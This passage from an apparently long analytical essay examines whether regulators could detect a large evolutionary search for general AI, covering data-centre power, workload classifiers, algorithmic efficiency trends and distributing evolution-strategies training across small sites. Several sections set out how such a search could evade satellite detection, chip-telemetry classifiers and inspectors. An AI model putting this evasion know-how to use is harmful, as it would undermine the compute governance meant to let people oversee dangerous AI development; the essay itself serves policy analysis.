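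Most operators would have no reason to build a secret site, though, because they could use a known one. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. The largest by power, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, so a 40-megawatt search would use about 4 per cent of its power. Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Anyone can find these data centres on a map, but that would not help them find the search.

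Outsiders often do not even know which company is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but labels that listing "speculative". Companies also often keep their rental agreements secret.

### Telling what the chips are doing

The owner of a data centre knows much more about it than a satellite analyst does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Providers need these records for billing and detecting fraud. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that runs its own chips has no provider keeping records.

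Researchers have trained programs called classifiers to identify what a computer is doing from such measurements. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) supplied early data, including more than 17,000 recordings of individual GPUs running ten common types of neural network. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from the Supercloud identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators trying to evade detection.

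Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings from a chip's built-in sensors can reveal machine-learning training. They took nine readings, one second apart, from each chip, covering measures such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It was less accurate, sometimes much less, when they disguised the training in ways it had not seen before.

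The operator controls the software that reads those sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false values unless the hardware prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. A regulator would need physical access to the machines to use this method.

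Both methods depend on a physical difference between training and inference. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which the network produces an output. Ordinary training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update leaves an especially recognisable trace in the power draw.

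A search may not show this difference clearly. If its candidates learn by following gradients, the chips will alternate between short periods of training and periods of testing, and testing a trained candidate is inference. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update, but a five-second sample of a search might contain only testing.

Evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's robot controllers, have no backward pass. They test altered copies of a network, so nearly all of the network's computation consists of forward passes. A monitor looking for backward passes might label this training as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot remove the extra energy use of training without giving up updates to the weights, but evolution strategies update the weights without the backward pass, which uses most of that extra energy.

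Much of a search may not look like AI work. Very little of POET's computation went to its networks, and both POET and AutoML-Zero ran on general-purpose processors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such processors out of their analysis of chip tracking. A search for general AI would probably need AI chips for larger candidates, but its simulated worlds might run partly on other hardware. Neither of the 2026 classifier studies tested its methods on a population search, so nobody knows how accurately those methods would label one.

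Labelling each job correctly would still not reveal the search. In the earlier example, a million candidates each need one H100 for a month, and a perfect classifier would label them as a million small training jobs. To recognise them as one search, someone would have to notice that the same customer was running similar programs and that each new batch began after the scores from the last one came in. A cloud provider could look for this pattern in its records, unless the customer had divided the work among several providers.

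Communication between chips gives monitors another way to recognize large training runs, but a search might not produce the same pattern. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, because the chips exchange data in characteristic ways. Their largest test used only eight chips, but they expect heavy communication to make larger runs distinctive too. When each candidate in a search fits on one chip, the chips need to send little more than a score back to the outer loop.

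False alarms would also take up a regulator's time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the work that was not training. If 10 of 1,000 jobs in a data centre were training and the same rate applied to whole jobs, a regulator would get about 30 false alarms along with the 10 correct ones. That may be manageable at a site where all training is forbidden. At an AI company's data centre, where much of the work is training, a regulator would learn very little from an alarm for training.

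Counting operations would not show what a computation is for either. Ansari discusses proposals for meters on chips that would record how much computation a customer had done, so nobody would have to rely on the customer's own figures. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread. A meter could show that a customer had used 10^26 FLOP, but the number would be the same for a search, a chatbot or a million unrelated experiments.

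The surest way to identify a search is to read its code, because the outer loop must contain the rules for making new candidates and choosing which to keep. Cloud providers do not normally look at customers' code, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep it private. Proposals for international agreements include inspectors inside data centres, who might also rerun part of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. These inspectors could probably recognise a search, but they would first need the right to enter and see what the machines were running.

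### A search inside an AI company

Companies that design AI by hand also try many ideas and discard most of them. A team may train dozens of small models to choose between two designs before it trains a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Researchers at a company do most of this work themselves, while the outer loop of an evolutionary search does it automatically.

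AI companies spend much of their computing budget on work that never reaches the public. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent paid for the final training runs of models it released. The figure was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

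These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments often leave chips idle while people fix errors or wait for results, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. The estimates for the two Chinese companies also have wide margins of error. Even so, the released models account for a minority of the spending, just as the winning candidate accounts for little of a search's computation.

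AI companies have greatly increased their spending on computation since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

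Part of this money pays for serving customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computation for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so research and development made up about 60 per cent of the two combined. If OpenAI divided its $50 billion in the same way, and spent a tenth of the research money on final training runs, it would have about $27 billion left for experiments and other development work in 2026. Renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP search would use less than 1 per cent of that, and renting them for a 10^27 FLOP search would use 4 to 8 per cent. OpenAI may divide its spending differently, but even a much smaller research budget could easily pay for the 10^26 FLOP search.

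The electricity use would not stand out either. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, so a 40-megawatt search would have used about 2 per cent of it for 100 days. A satellite image would look the same whether the chips were running a search, training an ordinary model or answering questions.

The company's own staff would be far more likely than outsiders to notice an evolutionary search. Someone has to approve a job that uses 29,000 chips, and colleagues who wanted those chips would ask what they were for. The search might also keep its chips busier than human researchers do, since it can start a new candidate as soon as the last one finishes. But an outside regulator would learn of the search only if an employee reported it, or if the company had to report its research computation as well as its finished models.

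Automation is making ordinary research look more like a search. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that can write and run code by themselves, had recently been doubling about every month. As agents do more of the work, a company can run experiments around the clock without hiring more people. If the agents also use the results of one experiment to choose the next, the company is already running something close to an outer loop, perhaps without anyone having decided to build an AI-GA.

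Someone with no history of AI research would attract more attention. A cloud provider would probably ask questions if an unknown firm wanted 29,000 chips for 100 days, if only to make sure it could pay. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, but their providers expect them to run huge numbers of experiments. A large search would therefore look most ordinary to outsiders at the companies best able to afford it.

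## How fast do efficiency gains lower the cost?

The power figures above assume that a search needs a fixed amount of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. When it improves tenfold, a search that needed 40 megawatts needs only 4 on the same chips.

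Efficiency gains can reduce a search's computation in two places. A more efficient inner loop reduces the computation for every candidate. A better outer loop finds a good design after fewer candidates, or trains most of them only briefly. The total is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation per candidate, so the two savings multiply. In the earlier example, a million candidates at 10^21 FLOP each required 10^27 FLOP. If a better training method cut the computation per candidate by a factor of 10, and a better outer loop needed only 10,000 candidates, the total would fall to 10^24 FLOP. Over 100 days, the search would then need about 0.4 megawatts instead of 400.

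Whoever runs a search gets much of the first saving from other people's work, since thousands of researchers are trying to make ordinary training more efficient and many publish their methods. Far fewer work on outer loops.

The two kinds of saving can also conflict. Training each candidate for a tenth of the time makes its score less reliable, so the outer loop may discard good designs and have to test more candidates to find another.

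### Cheaper ways to judge a candidate

Testing candidates uses the most computing, so most improvements to the outer loop estimate how good a candidate is without training it fully. The simplest way is to use a small stand-in for the real task. Researchers who want a network for large photographs can run the search on thumbnails and build only the best design at full size. This works as long as the designs rank in roughly the same order on both tasks.

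Early stopping saves computation by ending the training of weak candidates early. In successive halving, one version of this method, a search with 1,024 candidates gives each one 1/1,024 of a full training run, discards the worse half, doubles the allowance for the rest and repeats until one candidate has had a full run. Each of the 11 rounds takes as much computation as one full run, so the search takes 11 full runs instead of 1,024. But successive halving discards any design that starts slowly and would have ended up best. This risk is serious in open-ended search because POET solved its hardest courses only by indirect routes.

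The outer loop can also train a small model to predict a design's score from its features. It fully tests some designs to give the model examples, then trains only the new designs with promising predicted scores. In *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2018), Liu, Zoph and colleagues found that this approach trained up to five times fewer designs and used about eight times less computation than an earlier method searching the same set of designs. In *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2021), Mellor and colleagues scored networks before any training, which took seconds on one GPU.

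The largest savings came from sharing weights between candidates, so that each new design starts with what earlier ones have learned.

### Architecture search became thousands of times cheaper

Neural architecture search, the automated design of a network's wiring, shows how quickly these methods can reduce the cost.

Zoph and Le (2017), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to propose designs for another. They trained 12,800 of these designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, using 800 GPUs at once. The best design misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures, 0.09 percentage points less than a comparable human-designed network. A follow-up paper from the same group reports that the search took 28 days and 22,400 "GPU-hours", but 800 GPUs running for 28 days make 22,400 GPU-days, which is 24 times as much.

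This search was small by a regulator's standards, though later papers often cited it as an example of extravagant computing. It ran on K40 GPUs, which can each do about 4.3 trillion operations a second, so it used at most about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. About 300 H100s could do that in a day.

The follow-up paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018), reduced the search to 2,000 GPU-days. The search designed a small building block instead of a whole network, and the researchers stacked the block many times. They also used the block, called NASNet-A, in a larger network for a much harder set of photographs. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), by Esteban Real, who later led the work on AutoML-Zero, and colleagues, used evolution to design the same kind of block. That search took 3,150 GPU-days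 and produced the AmoebaNet designs.

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), usually known as ENAS, made the biggest reduction in computing. The method used one large network that contained every candidate. To test a candidate, the search switched on the relevant part and used the weights already there instead of training the candidate from scratch. The search took 0.45 GPU-days, or about 11 hours on one graphics card.

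Other researchers then replaced the outer loop's trial and error with gradients. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2019) gave every possible connection an adjustable strength, trained the strengths together with the weights, and kept the strongest connections. *PC-DARTS* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) did most of this on a quarter or less of the network's channels and took 0.1 GPU-days.

| Search | Search time (GPU-days) | Errors on CIFAR-10 (per cent) |
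|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65 |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 2.89 |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76 |
| PC-DARTS | 0.1 | 2.57 |

All the networks in the table except Zoph and Le's trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each picture and usually improves accuracy. Without it, ENAS had an error rate of 3.54 per cent, slightly lower than Zoph and Le's. ENAS therefore matched their result about 15 months after their paper first appeared, using roughly one 50,000th of the GPU time. Its graphics card was between two and three times as fast, so the reduction in operations was closer to 20,000-fold.

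ENAS was slightly less accurate than NASNet-A. With cutout, it misclassified 24 more of the 10,000 test images. PC-DARTS later recovered that lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The searches that used less computing also judged individual candidates less reliably, though this loss was less visible. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, found that leading methods did about as well on average as picking designs at random, and that sharing weights distorted the ranking of candidates so much that it no longer reflected how good they were. Liu and his colleagues had tried random search for DARTS and got an error rate of 3.29 per cent. This was worse than DARTS's 2.76 per cent, but better than that of the design that Zoph and Le found using 22,400 GPU-days and trained without cutout.

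Random search could do this well because people had chosen a set of possible designs in which most were good, so some of the apparent saving in computation came from human knowledge. An AI-GA is meant to work without much of that knowledge. It also could not share weights as easily, because candidates with different learning rules or environments are not parts of one big network.

The GPU-day figures also leave out some of the work. The 4 GPU-days for DARTS exclude 1 GPU-day spent choosing between the results of several runs and 1.5 GPU-days spent training the chosen network from scratch. With ENAS and PC-DARTS, the search became so short that training the chosen network could take longer than finding it.

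### A carbon estimate that was 88 times too high

Outsiders estimating how much computing a search used may not know which of these shortcuts it took. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the evolutionary search behind Google's Evolved Transformer, a language network, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The comparison spread widely in the press.

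*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the earlier estimate of the search's emissions to 3.2 tonnes, 1/88 of the earlier figure. The team included the three researchers who had run the search and knew what it had used.

Most of the error came from the inner loop. The search tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, but Strubell and her colleagues took the published number of training steps and assumed that each needed as much computation as a training step of the full-size model. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Google's hardware and data centre were more efficient than the averages Strubell's team used.

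Strubell's team made their 18.7-fold error even though they had a published paper to work from and nobody was trying to deceive them. The same error would make a search of 10^25 FLOP look like one of almost 2 × 10^26. A regulator who made that mistake might conclude that only a few companies could afford such a search, and look only at them.

### The cost of training language models

The best current evidence on algorithmic efficiency comes from language models. Barnett collects estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

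The low end matches *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

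The high end appears to come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how much less computation later models need to match an earlier one. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability looks efficient by comparison. The reader expected the figure to be close to the older estimates without those two models.

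This objection is convincing if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But the first successful search for general AI could easily resemble Grok 3, in that its operator used a huge amount of computation to make up for an inefficient method. The computation needed to repeat the result might then fall unusually fast for the first year or two, until the obvious waste was gone.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published some of their own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

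METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

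This does not establish a sevenfold increase in the rate of efficiency gains, because a developer can lower the loss with better methods or with more computation, and the loss figures alone do not separate the two. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, along with extra computation that had since become available. If so, the long-run trend may have changed much less than the graph suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of unseen text was small and that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have affected the scores.

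The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Broad capability indices do not show the 2026 break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

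Capability has nonetheless been rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. This growth also reflects both better methods and more computation.

Anthropic's disclosure is more useful here because it includes an amount of computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable models in the world. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic has confirmed the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers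 only "most" of them. He had earlier guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but lowered his estimate after the announcement.

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He added that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. Anthropic did not publish the exact computation for each model, so these figures do not give a yearly rate, but they do show that some of the most capable AI in the world needs no more computation than the 40-megawatt search in the earlier table.

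### How long before a search becomes small?

A constant yearly rate makes it easy to calculate how long a requirement will take to fall. Suppose a search needs 10^a FLOP now and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, it is 10^a / r^t. Setting this equal to a target of 10^b and taking logarithms gives:

t = (a − b) / log10(r)

Going from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP is a drop of three orders of magnitude. This takes about 6.3 years (3 / 0.477) if efficiency triples each year, or about 1.7 years (3 / 1.778) if it rises 60-fold each year. The table includes Ho's sixfold estimate and two of Cotra's anchors.

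| Fall in search cost (FLOP) | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^26 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^27 to 10^24 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Genome anchor (3 × 10^33) to 10^27 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Evolution anchor (10^41) to 10^27 | 29 | 18 | 8 |

The time needed depends as much on the initial computing requirement as on the rate of efficiency gains. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take 42 years to cover the 20 orders of magnitude between Shulman and Bostrom's lowest and highest guesses at how much computing an engineer could save. The formula can show how long a given requirement would remain a barrier, but not when the first search will succeed.

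More efficient chips shorten the time before a search could escape satellite detection. A 100-day search of 10^27 FLOP needs about 400 megawatts today, 40 times the rough limit for detection. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms alone, the power needed would fall to that limit in 3.4 years. If chips also did 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed would fall 4.8-fold a year and reach the limit in about 2.3 years. With the same chip gains and a 60-fold yearly gain from algorithms, it would take less than ten months.

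Barnett describes an extreme case in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, so governments could probably no longer restrain AI by controlling computation. A fast card that did 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A requirement of 10^27 FLOP would fall to that level in 11 to 12 years if efficiency rose threefold each year, and in about three years if it rose 60-fold each year.

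The rate may not stay constant. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. A regulator could try to slow such advances by limiting the computation available for research, but it is unclear how well this would work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on computation also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in spending slows that progress too. Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in training two large language models. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100s. This is a strong reason to doubt that a limit on computation would stop the computing requirement from falling, although it might slow the fall.

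### Whether these rates apply to a search

Many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A search with a million small candidates would get only the smaller benefit for each one. A rate measured on the largest models would therefore exaggerate how quickly the search's computing needs were falling.

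The historical record supports this concern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes a large, one-time correction in 2022 to how developers divided computation between model size and the amount of training text.

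A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a search with small candidates would take about 17 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.3 years at the lowest rate in Barnett's range.

Some parts of a search would hardly benefit from better language models. A better network design, for example, would barely have sped up POET, because its networks accounted for so little of the computation. Language model developers can also save computation by choosing better text from what people have already written, whereas an AI-GA has to generate its own training environments.

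But the computation needed for a search can also fall much faster than the computation needed to train a language model. The computation for architecture search fell about 20,000-fold in 15 months because one idea removed the need to train each candidate separately. At a threefold gain each year, the same fall would have taken nine years. Hardly anyone has tried to make open-ended search efficient, while thousands of people have looked for savings in language-model training, so search may have more large savings left to find. An operator might also avoid much of the computation by starting from pretrained models.

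Nobody has measured how fast efficiency gains reduce the computing needed for open-ended search. That would require several searches that reached the same result by different methods, and no search has yet come close to general AI. For now, the language-model figures are best used for the inner loop when its candidates are large neural networks. There is no reliable rate for the outer loop, and its history suggests long periods with little change and occasional very large drops in the computing needed.

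### Developers may spend the savings on larger searches

If a more efficient method lets a company do twice as much with the same chips, the company may keep using all of them to seek a more capable result instead of running a smaller search. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years, even as the methods improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year.

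Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that new ideas are worth little unless researchers can test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computation for experiments. An operator with a better outer loop would have the same incentive. The largest search in the world might therefore keep growing, and its data centre would remain easy to see.

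Anthropic's figures complicate this reply, since some leading models now use less computation than many outsiders had assumed. But the figures cover individual models, and a company's experiments can use far more computation. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The reply is about the largest search anyone chooses to run, but the least computation needed for a fixed capability can fall at the same time. Suppose a search first produces a dangerous AI at 10^27 FLOP. Each year after that, the leading operator uses four times as much computation, and the computation needed to repeat the original result falls threefold. After three years, the leader's search uses about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, while a copy of the original needs about 4 × 10^25. If the computation needed falls 60-fold a year instead, the copy needs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100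 could do in less than five months.

Leading developers' use of every chip they can get may therefore help a government stop the first dangerous search. The government would need another way to stop people who repeat the search later.

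## Can a search be spread over many small sites?

The power figures so far assume that a search runs in one place. If its operator could divide the work among many small sites, no single building would stand out, although the search would still need as many chips in total. How far the work can be divided depends on how much data the sites have to exchange, and a population search needs to exchange far less than ordinary training.

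### Why ordinary training keeps its chips together

Developers who train one model on many chips usually use data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the training data. At each step, every group calculates how it would change each weight, and the groups average these changes so that their copies stay identical. As Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, this method has traditionally required special high-speed networks inside a single cluster.

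The changes take up as much space as the model itself, which is 20 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each. A link of 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed in a modern data centre, carries that in 0.4 seconds, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If each training step took five seconds of computing, chips joined by the home connection would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

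Very large models pose a further problem because they do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers have to split them across several chips, which exchange intermediate results during every step.

### What a population search has to send

Each site can train and test its own candidates, because the candidates in a population do not have to stay identical. In the earlier example of a million candidates at 10^21 FLOP each, one H100 could work on one candidate for a month and then send back only its score. A search with many generations would need faster results, and so more chips per candidate. If the outer loop is looking for an architecture or a learning rule, a site can send even the winner as a short program, since another site can train it again from that description.

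Some searches also pass on a candidate's learned weights. POET did this with its controllers, whose 2,700 weights take up only about 11 kilobytes. A language model trained with 10^21 FLOP might have 3 billion weights, or 6 gigabytes. The home connection could send that in about eight minutes, which is very short compared with a month of training.

Some searches are harder to spread over many sites. ENAS saved most of the computation in architecture search by having all its candidates use and update one set of weights. Distant sites running such a search would have to keep exchanging those weights, so an operator might have to choose between a search that uses less computation and one that is easier to spread out.

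Volunteers can pool a lot of hardware for work that splits into separate parts. Folding@Home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10^18 operations per second, according to Kryś and colleagues. At that rate it could have done about 9 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure does not translate directly to AI, which puts different demands on the hardware. But a population search with small candidates would resemble Folding@Home more than ordinary training does, because each machine could work alone for long periods.

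### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's controllers, need even less communication. Here the workers improve one model together. They all start with the same weights, and each adds its own small random changes and tests the altered copy. They then combine the results:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (rescaled score × random change)

Suppose a model had only one weight, equal to 1.00. One worker tries a change of +0.02 and scores 60, and another tries −0.01 and scores 40. Rescaling the scores around their average gives +1 and −1. Multiplying each change by its rescaled score and averaging the results gives (0.02 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.015. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 1.015, so the weight has moved in the direction of the higher-scoring change.

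For a large model, a full list of random changes would be as long as the list of weights, so each worker sends only its score and a short number called a seed. A computer generates random numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The other workers can therefore use the seed to rebuild the changes, apply the formula and arrive at the same new weights.

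Salimans, Ho and colleagues used this idea to train networks for control tasks and games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) points out that each test adds only a fixed amount of data to send, however large the network is. With a population of 30, and 16 bytes for each seed and score, the workers would exchange about 500 bytes per step, compared with 20 gigabytes for ordinary training of a 10-billion-weight model.

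Researchers do not always write their software to take advantage of this. In *DART-ES* (2026), the workers return only average scores, but a main worker then calculates the new weights and sends the whole updated model to the others. That is reasonable inside a cluster, where copying a model takes little time, but it would be slow between distant sites.

*SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) is a system for slow networks, built around a close relative of evolution strategies. Each participant tests a random change in both directions, then sends a seed for rebuilding the change and a number for how far to move along it. Participants forward each new message once to their neighbours, until everyone has it. With many participants, rebuilding everyone's changes becomes a burden, so *SeedFlood* restricts the changes to a shared set of directions that the software can add up quickly. The tests used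 language models of 1.3 and 1.7 billion weights and networks of up to 128 participants. In the largest networks, the results were comparable to those of gradient methods that sent far more data, but *SeedFlood* took 5,000 rounds of training, compared with 500 for the gradient methods.

There is still little evidence about how such a search would work with a large model on distant sites. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest experiments with the method and credits most of the computing to Isambard-AI, a national research facility in Britain. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions spreading the work across data centres only as a future possibility.

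### Results with large language models

Until 2025, researchers had applied evolution strategies directly to networks of at most a few million weights. That year, Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on Countdown, a task that involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target. For comparison, they also trained the same models with two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. One was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

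Evolution strategies needed a population of only 30 to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 55.1 per cent. They also did better than reinforcement learning on the other six models, and every method had the same total number of training evaluations.

It is surprising that such a small population works at all. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate how much noise the random changes add to the estimated direction of improvement, assuming that the score changes linearly with small changes in the weights. The average squared error, relative to the squared length of the true direction, is roughly the number of weights divided by the population size. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights and a population of 30, the error would be about 750 times as long as the true direction.

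Much of this noise seems to be harmless in a model that is already trained. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but that resetting most of the changed weights to their old values had little effect on performance on the trained task. They also found that larger models needed smaller populations. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward, on a scale of 0 to 1, by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

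Results on a wider range of tests are less favourable than those on Countdown. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and measured how often a model was right on one try and how often it was right at least once in 32 tries. The table gives average scores for two of their four models.

| Model and training | Right on one try (per cent) | Right at least once in 32 (per cent) |
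|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights, before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| with GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| with evolution strategies | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, before training | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| with GRPO | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| with evolution strategies | 59.6 | 83.1 |

GRPO did better on single answers, and evolution strategies did better over many tries. On the larger model, evolution strategies barely changed the result over 32 tries and slightly lowered the single-answer score.

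Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Beyond the Best Guess* for models of up to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning did better on the first answer, but evolution strategies usually did better when the models had about two or more tries. The comparisons at 14 and 32 billion weights are less well controlled because they used reinforcement-learning models published by other groups. The advantage over many tries would matter in a search that can check its own answers, because only one of them needs to be right.

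A larger population also takes more work to test. Sarkar and colleagues reduced this work by building each set of changes from two short lists of numbers instead of a full block. A 4,096 by 4,096 block needs about 8,000 random numbers this way instead of nearly 17 million, and all the altered copies can share most of their calculations. With large populations, this made training about 100 times as fast for models with a billion weights or more, and brought it to as much as 91 per cent of the speed of running the model. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the noise at a width of 4,096, but they construct a case in which it pushes a model away from the best solution.

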